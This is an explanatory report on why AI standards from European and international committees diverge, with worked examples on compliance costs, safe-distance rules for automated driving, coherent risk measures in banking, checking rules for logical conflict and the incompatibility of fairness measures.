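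National bodies are so short of experts that they accept almost anyone who pays the fee. The same academic recalled newcomers who joined a group on natural language processing to find out what natural language processing was. Experts from different fields bring their own definitions, and one interviewee said that 80 per cent of the work is establishing what people are talking about. Another described the finished text as a patchwork of concepts from various places. This may be why the draft of EN 18286 takes "AI system" from the AI Act and "inference" from an ISO/IEC vocabulary.

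The most serious accusation concerns large companies with staff in several national delegations. The academic remembered presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from different countries, all employed by the same company, object within ten seconds. Two other interviewees described similar behaviour. Experts from large companies replied that they bring knowledge and resources that nobody else offers, and some interviewees outside industry agreed. Gornet suspects that experts on all sides used the interviews to promote their positions. The thesis does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the academic's story.

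### Fundamental rights in a technical committee

The AI Act requires the committee's standards to help protect fundamental rights, a subject few engineers had dealt with before. An industry expert told Gornet that people in IT believe ethics cannot be standardised, and expected a fairly general framework at most. A consumer representative also saw limits to what standards should do, arguing that only democratically adopted laws should define people's rights, but that a standard can set conditions for respecting them. Another interviewee wanted standards to require companies to prove that they had considered the risks to rights.

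Industry and civil society therefore both had reasons to prefer documentation to numerical limits. The committee settled on "high-level requirements", which are more specific than the law but do not set thresholds or prescribe a particular test. At the time, it planned to put hundreds of them into one framework covering every subject the Commission had requested, but it has since split the subjects among several documents. Computer scientists, mostly from universities, wanted more technical detail because they feared loopholes. They had reason to, since an ISO vocabulary defines "performance" as a "measurable result" without specifying what a provider should measure.

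When a committee leaves the threshold open, as JTC 21 did in its draft on risk management, the disagreement over where to set it passes to the companies.

### Companies preparing for the AI Act

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations in the EU about how they were preparing for the standards. The organisations, which included the model developer Mistral, had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and worked in fields such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing, law and defence. All three researchers have ties to the industry. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works, and Jäck works for a policy institute linked to a venture capital firm. They mostly report that "several" or "most" companies held a view, without exact counts.

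Many companies did not know what the rules would require of them. A healthcare firm was sure that its imaging tool was a medical device but did not know how adding a language component would change its obligations. A manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating performance an assessor would accept. Much of this uncertainty arose because the committee had not finished the standards.

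Only a small fraction of the companies actively helped write standards. Smaller companies cited a lack of money, staff and knowledge, and several said the process was skewed towards large corporations.

The complaints about inconsistency between countries mostly concerned laws. A legal technology start-up had trouble reconciling the duty to keep logs with professional secrecy laws, which differ between EU member states. The rules would conflict if one required a copy of every client document and another prohibited keeping it, but the firm could comply with both if the log only had to show that the system processed a document at a certain time. Kilian and colleagues do not say which situation the start-up faced. A financial technology company feared a repeat of the EU's second payment services directive, which member states had interpreted differently. Healthcare companies said that differences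 between regulatory frameworks already delayed their entry into the EU and made the United States a more attractive first market. A common standard could narrow differences in interpretation, but it could not override a national secrecy law.

### What compliance costs

None of these studies measured what inconsistent standards cost. The companies gave Kilian and colleagues estimates of what they expected to spend on compliance:

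- about €100,000 a year for dedicated staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time;
- more than €200,000 for certification, according to a medical technology company;
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year, according to companies in legal technology.

A company would have to pay much of this even if one committee had written a consistent set of standards. To measure how much work overlap adds, researchers would need to compare following two standards with following one. If a firm needs 1,000 hours for the first standard and 1,300 for both, duplication accounts for at most 300 hours, and probably fewer, because the second standard likely has some new requirements.

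The estimates show why size matters, since one full-time compliance officer is 5 per cent of a workforce of 20 but 0.025 per cent of a workforce of 4,000. Experience matters too, as companies that already followed the EU's rules for medical devices were more confident than companies new to regulation.

Buying the standards would be a smaller expense. At typical prices of €100 to €300 each, the roughly 35 standards then planned would cost between €3,500 and €10,500 in total. Kilian and colleagues expected the standards to become free after the 2024 court ruling on access to harmonised standards, but ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright.

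Time may be the tighter limit. Most of the companies thought a single standard takes about 12 months to implement. Even after the EU's postponement, they may have only about six months to implement the risk management standard.

### A business organisation and a consumer representative

In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 45 million companies, gives three reasons why standards overlap. Governments commission their own standards, as the EU did. Standards bodies start new projects to follow trends when a small change to an existing document would do. Some participants use the drafting to pursue political or trade aims.

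The Chamber wants governments to put industry-led international standards ahead of national and regional ones, and regional standards to be identical to ISO/IEC texts wherever possible. This would benefit its members, because they could follow one text in many markets and many of them could help write it. The paper warns of higher costs, especially for small firms, but gives no figures. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether the different definitions of risk, transparency and robustness have significant effects in practice.

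The consumer representative whom Gornet interviewed thought that the international standards bodies do not care about the AI Act and that management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 leave too much to the company. European consumer organisations can join CEN-CENELEC's work directly, but an industry interviewee pointed out that they have no say at international level because they belong to no national standards body. Adopting international standards unchanged would therefore move decisions to committees where these groups have less influence. The International Chamber of Commerce calls for civil society to take part, but the funding and tax incentives it proposes are for companies.

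### Testing five explanations

Schiff identifies five challenges for AI standards: contested ideas such as fairness are hard to turn into technical requirements; most standards are voluntary; many overlap or compete; committees work more slowly than the technology changes; and interest groups and states disagree. Overlap is part of the fragmentation itself, so it cannot also be the cause. Voluntary status lets differences persist but does not create them, because nobody has to reconcile documents that companies are free to ignore.

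The interviews point to five possible causes, each of which should leave a different pattern in the documents.

| Explanation | Inconsistency it should mainly produce |
|---|---|
| Documents serve different purposes | Differences of meaning, and duplication where the procedures are similar |
| Standards bodies and states compete for influence | Duplication |
| Consensus is slower than the technology | Gaps |
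| Participation is unequal | Lenient requirements, and gaps on subjects that matter mostly to absent groups |
| Values are disputed | Differences of meaning and strictness, and possibly contradictions |

The most likely reason for the two meanings of risk is that the committees have different purposes. JTC 21 defines risk as harm because it has to support a law about harm to people, while SC 42, the international AI committee, defines it as uncertainty because it writes for organisations anywhere in the world. Gornet reports one interviewee's estimate that about 80 per cent of JTC 21's experts also work in SC 42. If that is roughly right, the experts can hardly be unaware of the difference. Purpose cannot explain every inconsistency, though, because JTC 21 gave "harm" different definitions in two drafts that it meant companies to use together.

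Plenty of testimony describes competition for influence. The owner of the small firm openly told Gornet that the business benefited when countries adopted definitions that matched its product. Schiff describes governments, companies and professional bodies racing to write the definitive rulebook. In *European standardization in flux*, which draws partly on ten research interviews with policymakers and lobbyists in Brussels, Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had taken an unusually active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Most people spoke to them only off the record, so readers cannot trace every claim to its source.

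Experts who sit on both the European and international committees press Europe to adopt the international texts unchanged, because a single standard is cheaper to write and follow. Many of these experts come from large companies, so the companies that other interviewees accuse of dominating the process often argue against duplication. Their influence is more likely to leave a standard vague or unfinished than to produce a duplicate. A company loses less when a committee fails to agree on an AI standard than on a telecommunications one, because most AI systems work on their own, while a phone that cannot call other phones is useless.

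Slow consensus explains some gaps. One interviewee said JTC 21 needed two years to produce two paragraphs proposing its framework, and another feared that standards that take almost three years would be obsolete when published. Some of the delay is deliberate. An expert who wants to stop a standard can spend three hours on one paragraph until the others give up. But slowness does not explain all of the fragmentation. The International Chamber of Commerce blames overlap partly on standards bodies that start new projects too readily. Committees also disagree about the word "risk", which was in use long before generative AI.

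Both sets of interviews support the claim that participation is unequal, but the case that this causes inconsistency is weaker. If the same large companies dominated every committee, the standards might be biased in their favour but would probably agree with one another. Unequal participation produces inconsistent documents only when different groups dominate different committees. It can also produce inconsistent practice, when the dominant group keeps thresholds out of the text and each company sets its own. Some civil society experts also preferred documentation to thresholds, so large companies are not solely responsible for leaving thresholds out.

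Disputes about values affect the most important words in AI ethics. Schiff points out that "bias" can mean a statistical gap in error rates or the lasting effects of historical discrimination. A bank that equalises its error rates has removed the statistical bias, but some applicants may still have lower incomes because of past discrimination. Committees that choose different meanings will write different tests. But experts who cannot agree on values often write something general enough for everyone to accept, and general statements rarely contradict each other. This may help explain why the documents compared so far often differ in meaning and strictness but hardly ever contradict one another. Disputes about values also cannot explain overlap on subjects that raise no moral disagreement, such as how to number and store documents.

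### Is some diversity useful?

Schiff accepts that several standards can be better than one, because they can fit particular sectors. The same requirement can demand very different engineering in different applications. In an example from Kilian and colleagues, a high-frequency trading system needs logs accurate to the millisecond, while slower applications do not. Gornet argues that JTC 21's standards stay vague because they must cover every high-risk use. He recommends standards for individual sectors and technologies, which could set stricter requirements. A standard for hiring filters, for example, could set a limit on wrongful rejections.

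Schiff, by contrast, argues that the number of documents overwhelms small companies in particular. IEEE alone has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on ethics and a separate certification programme, but offers no tool for choosing among them. Each standard also refers to others, some of them mandatory, and those refer to more. A company may therefore pick the simplest standard rather than the best. Auditors may also have a reason to favour undemanding standards, because companies that want a certificate can go to another auditor.

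When several standards cover the same product, companies may pick the easiest. A company that wants a certificate for "ethical AI" can choose among several standards, but a maker of heart monitors cannot avoid a strict medical standard by following one for cars. Sector standards would therefore not create this problem if each sector had only one standard on a given subject.

The effect on small firms depends on what they sell. An interviewee from a small company told Gornet that such firms are usually specialised and prefer specific instructions, so a detailed standard for their sector might save them work. Another interviewee warned that ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to every sector, could put small companies out of business if it became a harmonised standard. The International Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, expects international standards to lower barriers for small firms.

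Sector standards would be hardest on companies that sell one system to many industries. Gornet concedes that these companies could struggle with a large number of separate texts. For example, a 15-person start-up that sells the same document-reading model to hospitals, banks and courts might have to test it against three definitions of accuracy, even if most of the work is the same. Shared definitions and test methods would let it reuse that work, while each sector could still set its own limits.

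## What a common set of axioms would have to supply

Some researchers want to go beyond shared definitions and test methods and derive the requirements themselves from a small set of axioms, so that a program could check any two standards for conflict. Nobody has done this for AI as a whole, but researchers and committees have built parts of it for driving, robot ethics and the vocabulary of risk. The best precedent is in finance, where banking regulators adopted a measure of risk that satisfies a published set of axioms.

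### How an axiomatic system works

Every definition uses other words, which need definitions of their own. A chain of definitions therefore either runs in a circle, like CEN-CENELEC's definition of a conflicting standard, or stops at undefined words. In an axiomatic system, the chain stops at a few chosen terms, which are listed as undefined. Axioms about these terms are assumed without proof, and everything else follows by logic.

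A small example has three undefined terms, "person", "system" and "oversees", and three axioms:

1. There are five systems.
2. At least one person oversees each system.
3. No person oversees more than two systems.

Anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept that there are at least three people, since two could oversee only four systems.

An interpretation gives the undefined terms a meaning. For example, "people" could mean doctors and "systems" diagnostic models, or dispatchers and driverless trains. A single interpretation in which every axiom is true proves that the axioms are consistent. One such interpretation has three doctors who oversee two, two and one of the models. Adding a fourth axiom, that there are exactly two people, would make the axioms inconsistent because no interpretation could satisfy all four. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an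 auditor working from inconsistent axioms could prove both that a product conforms and that it doesn't.

Interpretations also show whether an axiom is redundant. If one doctor oversees all five models, axioms 1 and 2 hold but axiom 3 fails. Axiom 3 is therefore independent of the other two, meaning that it doesn't follow from them.

Axioms only partly fix the meaning of a word. One hospital might take "oversees" to mean watching every diagnosis as it appears, while another takes it to mean reading a monthly report, and both would satisfy the axioms. A committee that wanted to rule out the monthly report as oversight would have to add an axiom, for instance that whoever oversees a system can stop it within ten seconds.

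### Terms and rules for AI standards

A foundation for AI standards would need at least four basic terms, and current documents disagree about each of them or leave it open.

| Term | What the axioms would have to settle | A disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which software counts, and where a system ends | A hand-written rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence |
| Harm | Who or what can suffer it | A sluice that drains a pond and kills the fish |
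| Evidence | Which results support which claims, and how strongly | An attack success rate of 10 per cent per attempt or 41 per cent per prompt |
| Duty | Who must do what, and by when | A break-in by an AI agent, reportable after 5 days in one place and 15 in another |

"Evidence" may be the hardest term to define. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and attributes this to the lack of a general theory of measurement. "Harm" is hard to define because it depends on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. The workshop's participants also had no agreed language for writing such requirements, and wanted one that could express both absolute rules, such as never exceeding a speed limit,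 and statistical ones.

The foundation would also need rules for getting from the axioms to requirements. Suppose a committee adopts two axioms:

- A provider may release a system only if it has evidence that the system fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses.
- A test counts as evidence only if a system that fails exactly that often would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

By the same calculation as for the pedestrian detector, the provider needs about 3,000 independent, representative tests without a dangerous failure. This requirement follows from the axioms, so the committee does not need to negotiate it. Another committee could start from a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 and derive a requirement of about 30,000 tests. The two standards would still differ in strictness, but anyone could trace the difference to a single number, although the logic does not show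 which number is right.

### Shared concepts and shared clauses

Committees that write standards for toys, machinery or medical devices can already take basic terms such as harm, hazard and risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51. But the guide has no rules from which a committee could derive a limit.

ISO's management-system standards share more. Since 2012, ISO has given them the same main clauses in the same order: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. They also share core definitions and much of their wording. A company certified to ISO 9001 for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI can therefore hold one management review for all three.

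The common structure reduces duplication, but it also spreads its assumptions. The shared text defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", so every committee that adopts it starts with the organisational meaning of risk, even if its readers care mainly about harm to people. A common foundation makes standards consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the law.

### A formal vocabulary of risk

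Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin have tried to bridge the two meanings of risk in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). They present two ontologies, which are machine-readable vocabularies of concepts and the relations between them. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts and 61 relations. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific concepts, including 118 purposes for which people use AI and 44 sources of risk.

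AIRO defines risk as a state of uncertainty associated with an AI system that has the potential to cause harm. It also separates consequences from impacts, which ISO's vocabulary tends to merge. A "consequence" is the direct outcome of a risk and affects objectives, while an "impact" is the effect of a consequence on individuals, groups, society or the environment. When the hiring filter wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer's failure to recruit a qualified person is a consequence, and the applicant's lost job is an impact. Golpayegani and colleagues introduced the distinction in response to the Joint Research Centre's criticism that ISO/IEC documents focus on the organisation.

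The vocabulary also makes it possible to derive some conclusions about a system from its description. The researchers found that five facts largely determine whether a system falls under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses: its domain, its purpose, its capability, who uses it and who is subject to it. They wrote these conditions as machine-readable rules, so if a provider describes its product in the vocabulary, a program can work out the likely legal category.

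Golpayegani and colleagues used automated reasoning programs to test both ontologies for logical consistency. The result is weaker than it may appear, because a reasoner can find a contradiction only if some axiom rules something out. AIRO does not declare most concepts mutually exclusive, and it leaves open what some relations may connect, so a reasoner will seldom find a conflict in it. The researchers had reasons for omitting such axioms. For example, an employer that builds its own hiring filter is both its provider and its deployer, so an axiom that nobody can be both would be false. The test also covered only the ontologies themselves, so it does not show that the AI Act is consistent with ISO's standards.

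The work began in 2021 and went through seven versions of the AI Act. The general concepts hardly changed, while the number of specific ones kept growing, so the researchers split the ontology in two. This is some evidence that a small core of concepts can stay stable when the law changes.

Of 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper, 22, including software from IBM researchers, reuse the ontology. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has merged both ontologies into its Data Privacy Vocabulary. This is not adoption by a standards body, because W3C community groups do not issue W3C standards.

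### A safe distance as a theorem

Automated driving has the most developed example of safety rules derived from stated assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They considered it impractical to prove safety by miles driven, since confirming a target of one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles.

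No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on all sides can't escape if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes one. It starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out as five principles:

- do not hit the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
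- do not insist on the right of way;
- be careful where visibility is poor;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For each traffic situation, engineers turn these principles into a condition that the car can check now and a response that keeps it safe from then on. When one car follows another in a single lane, the condition is a minimum gap:

gap > vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

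The car behind is travelling at speed v and the car in front at speed u. The car behind takes at most ρ seconds to react and could accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes comfortably at b, while the car in front may brake as hard as B. If the right-hand side is negative, any gap above zero is enough.

The proof covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car speeds up until it reacts. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. Because the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so the cars never touch if they are apart at both moments.

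Hasuo cites example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the minimum gap is

6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 ≈ 34 metres.

The logic does not set these values. According to slides from IEEE (2022), a German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value for B, the gap grows to 39 metres. If B stays at 8 m/s² but the car takes a full second to react, the gap grows to about 57 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that companies would have to settle such values with regulators, and Hasuo notes that the values depend on traffic law, local custom and the vehicle.

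Two other papers make the reasoning in RSS more formal. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS in a program for checking proofs and proves that cars driving in the same direction do not collide. It also converts the model into code for which the proof still holds. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, which makes it possible to derive what else the rules imply.

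Even so, Hasuo can prove that the following car doesn't hit the one in front, but can only argue informally that it behaves responsibly, because nobody has defined the five principles mathematically. The theorem also assumes that the car measures the gap correctly. If its camera measures 35 metres when the gap is 25, the car will be too close even though the measurement satisfies the 34-metre rule.

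IEEE has taken up part of this approach. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that a working group of about 30 organisations, with one vote each, drew on RSS and other research for IEEE 2846-2022. The standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about other road users. In the draft described in the slides, these assumptions are limits without numbers, such as a maximum braking rate for the vehicle in front, and there are no pass-or-fail criteria for particular traffic situations. IEEE published a separate guide in 2024 on choosing values for these limits.

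According to IEEE's web page for the working group, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the whole vehicle. Competitors agreed on which assumptions a safety model must consider, but left the values to developers and governments. Two car makers could therefore consider the same assumption, calculate gaps of 34 and 39 metres, and both follow the standard.

### Axioms in an ethics standard

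IEEE has also published a standard that consists largely of axioms. IEEE (2021) describes IEEE 7007-2021 as a set of ontologies, written in a formal logical language, for the ethical design of robots and automation systems. The standard is still active, and a related project, P7007.1, will extend it to the risks of AI systems, including those that don't control robots.

*The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard that covers norms, data protection, transparency and the handling of violations. Under some of the standard's axioms, a system that breaks a norm triggers a process that identifies who is responsible, and an authority must justify the result with recorded facts.

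Suppose a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp. Under the axioms, nobody may hold the robot responsible if it acted alone. If it belonged to a team directed by people and its action caused the violation, it may share responsibility for breaking an ethical norm, but never for breaking the law. These axioms are value judgements written as logic. A philosopher who thinks only people can be responsible would reject the axiom that allows shared responsibility, and no proof could settle that disagreement.

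IEEE 7007 helps with differences of meaning, since two teams that use it can use software to check whether they mean the same thing by "norm violation". It helps less with conflicts between rules. It states that no standard can be consistent with every data protection law, because these laws vary by place and keep changing, and it leaves compliance to users.

### Proposals for AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the form that a derivation for any AI system could take. The derivation requires a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

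RSS roughly fits this pattern, with the motion of cars as its world model and the absence of collisions as its specification. The pattern is much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the world model would have to include how patients act on that advice. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually can't be expressed mathematically. The framework also leaves the content of the safety specification open, so two committees could use it to prove compliance with incompatible ideas of harm.

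Usman Zafar gives the most direct answer to fragmented standards, proposing six axioms for AI governance as a "unified axiomatic foundation". Twelve checks derived from them would run automatically whenever developers change their software. Zafar acknowledges that a system needs an outside source to establish whether its outputs are correct in meaning, cause or purpose. Whoever provides that source would therefore have to settle most of the disputed questions. If two committees disagree about whether a lost wage is harm, a system that follows the six axioms will use whichever answer it is given.

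In another paper, Zafar presents a "minimal" set of ten axioms and reports proofs that each is independent of the rest. Each also supports at least one of nine theorems, on topics such as recovery from unsafe states. A set of six and a set of ten can both be minimal, because minimality depends on what the author wants to prove. Axioms can also be independent and consistent but still be the wrong ones. Even plausible axioms can conflict, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that four conditions on accountability in groups of people and AI agents do.

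Zafar also proves that a program can decide whether any system with a finite number of states complies with the ten axioms. In practice, the check may take far too long. A system with only 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, though programs can sometimes avoid going through them one by one. No standards body is known to have adopted either set of axioms.

### Four axioms for financial risk

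Banks faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had many ways to express the risk of a portfolio in a single number. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, did not propose one more formula. They asked what any sensible measure should satisfy, and gave four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
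- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain amount of cash to a position lowers its risk by that amount.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

The fourth axiom is that diversification should not add risk. Value at risk, the measure banks used most, can violate it. At the 95 per cent level, value at risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of at most 5 per cent.

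Suppose a bank holds two independent positions, each of which has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Each position's value at risk at the 95 per cent level is 0, because the probability of any loss is below 5 per cent. When the positions are combined, the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, which is above 5 per cent, while the probability of losing more than 100 is only 0.16 per cent. The combined value at risk is therefore 100, even though the separate values add up to 0.

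Expected shortfall avoids this. It is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. For one position, these consist of 4 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 1 with no loss, so the average is 80. For both, they consist of 0.16 points with a loss of 200 and 4.84 with a loss of 100:

(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2.

| Measure at 95 per cent | Each position | Sum of the two | Both together |
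|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in 2012 and adopted the change in January 2016, about 17 years after the axioms appeared. Its main stated reason was that value at risk ignores how large the extreme losses are. If each position above lost a million instead of 100, its value at risk would still be 0. The axioms had helped to discredit value at risk, but the reform came only after a financial crisis.

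The Committee replaced value at risk at 99 per cent with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent. If losses follow a bell curve, the two give almost the same figure, about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They diverge when extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve. The axioms didn't determine the new level, since expected shortfall satisfies them at 95, 97.5 or 99 per cent, and so does the worst possible loss.

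The new measure, expected shortfall, was harder to test. To check value at risk at 99 per cent, a supervisor counts the days when losses exceed the forecast, and should find two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is the average loss on the worst six or so days, and one extreme day can change that average greatly.

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, also proved that no scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of expected shortfall alone, the way squared error rewards an honest forecast of an average. Some experts concluded that expected shortfall could not be tested. Acerbi and Székely (2014) replied that a scoring rule is necessary for ranking competing models but not for testing one, and proposed tests. Fissler and Ziegel (2016) then showed that scoring rules do exist for joint forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall.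 As a compromise, the Basel rules use expected shortfall to set a bank's capital but test its model by counting how often losses exceed value at risk.

Some of the axioms are also open to dispute. Doubling a very large position may more than double its risk, because the bank may be unable to sell it quickly without driving down the price. Other mathematicians have therefore replaced the third and fourth axioms with a weaker one that still favours diversification.

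The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a standard allows each AI system at most a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. A hospital that runs two independent systems, each with a 4 per cent chance of such a failure, satisfies the standard, although the chance that at least one fails is 7.84 per cent. A provider whose product has a 7.84 per cent chance of failing could pass by dividing it into two modules and having each assessed separately.

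Committees could test AI metrics against axioms without agreeing on a complete theory of safety. One axiom might be that an agent that succeeds more often should not score lower for reliability. The consistency metric used by Rabanser and colleagues breaks this rule by design, so a buyer who needs reliability in the engineering sense would know not to use it alone. Another axiom might be that a product's grade should change only if its behaviour does. AILuminate's grades break this rule because they depend on a reference system that can improve.

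### Six months or thirty days

A logical check can also find contradictions between requirements. Suppose one rule tells a hospital to keep the logs of its AI systems for six months, and another tells it to delete personal data after 30 days. Written for a program, with six months as 180 days, they become:

1. For every log entry x and every day t up to day 180, the hospital keeps x on day t.
2. For every item of personal data x and every day t after day 30, the hospital does not keep x on day t.

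The program searches for a situation in which both rules hold. It finds one, a hospital whose logs contain no personal data, so the two rules are consistent. If someone adds the fact that at least one log entry is personal data, the program reports a contradiction, because on day 31 the hospital must both keep and not keep that entry.

The result depends on what "log entry" means. An entry might record a patient's name and the fact that a model processed a scan at 09:14 and issued a warning. If the first rule concerns only the event, the hospital can delete the name after 30 days, keep the rest for another 150 and satisfy both rules. But if the ward scanned only one patient that morning, the time alone may identify the patient, and the rest of the entry would still be personal data. Somebody has to decide whether it is before the program can give a useful answer.

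Programs of this kind can check hundreds of rules together and, when they find a contradiction, return a small group of rules that cause it. They would catch the conflict in the earlier medical assistant example, where any two of the three requirements can be met but all three cannot. Translating the standards into logic is the slow part. A translator who reads "should" as "must" will introduce conflicts that aren't in the standards, and one who uses the same symbol for "robust" in two standards that mean different things by it will hide that difference.

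Some logs must contain personal data. For certain systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras, the AI Act requires logs that identify the people who checked the results. A rule to delete personal data after 30 days without exception would contradict a duty to keep those logs for six months. The operator then needs a rule for deciding which takes priority. Lawyers commonly let a law override a company policy, a specific rule override a general one, and a later rule override an earlier one. These principles can also conflict, for instance when the specific rule is older than the general one.

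A program can apply a priority between the two rules but has no basis for choosing it. If the retention rule ranks higher, the operator keeps the names until day 180 and then deletes them. If the deletion rule ranks higher, the operator deletes them after day 30 and keeps an incomplete log. The AI Act sets the priority itself, because its six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU's general data protection law sets no 30-day limit. It allows organisations to keep personal data for as long as the purpose requires, and that purpose can be complying with a legal duty to keep logs. A company's own 30-day policy is not a law, so the six-month minimum would override it.

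## What axioms cannot settle, and other ways to align standards

Some reasonable requirements cannot all hold at once, however carefully a committee defines its terms. Researchers have proved this for several common measures of fairness, but the committee still has to decide which requirement to give up. Other ways of aligning standards, such as shared vocabularies and mutual recognition, avoid some of these decisions by letting each government keep its own requirements.

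### Three measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default, and rejects everyone the model flags. Three measures describe its mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The miss rate is the share of defaulters the model doesn't flag. The false positive rate is the share of reliable applicants it flags. A fairness standard could plausibly require each measure to be equal for younger and older applicants.

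Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links the three measures to the base rate p, which here is the share of a group who would default:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose half of the younger applicants and a fifth of the older ones would default. The first factor is then 1 for the younger group and 0.25 for the older, so the false positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent respectively.

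Each group has 1,000 applicants. In the younger group, the model flags 400 of the 500 defaulters and 100 of the 500 reliable applicants. In the older group, it flags 160 of the 200 defaulters and 40 of the 800 reliable applicants. In both groups, the model catches 80% of defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags are defaulters. But a reliable younger applicant is four times as likely to be refused a loan as a reliable older one.

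The bank can equalise any two of the measures by changing the third.

| What the bank equalises | Precision, younger / older | Miss rate, younger / older | False positive rate, younger / older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |

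To equalise miss and false positive rates, the bank has to reject 120 more reliable older applicants without catching any more defaulters. With equal precision and false positive rates, it lends to 400 of the 500 younger defaulters. If the two groups' default rates differ, a model that catches any defaulters can equalise all three measures only by never flagging a reliable applicant. A standard that required all three to be equal would therefore be impossible to meet in practice. If three standards each required one of them, a bank could comply with any two but not all three.

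The formula explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Both could be right about the numbers, because the two groups reoffended at different rates, but they disagreed about which measure mattered. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51 per cent of the Black and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates would still make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones,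 which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- among people with a score of, say, 30 per cent, 30 per cent in each group default (calibration);
- defaulters have the same average score in both groups;
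- reliable people have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate. If reliable people score x on average and defaulters score y, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model predicts every case perfectly. This result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who estimates probabilities by hand.

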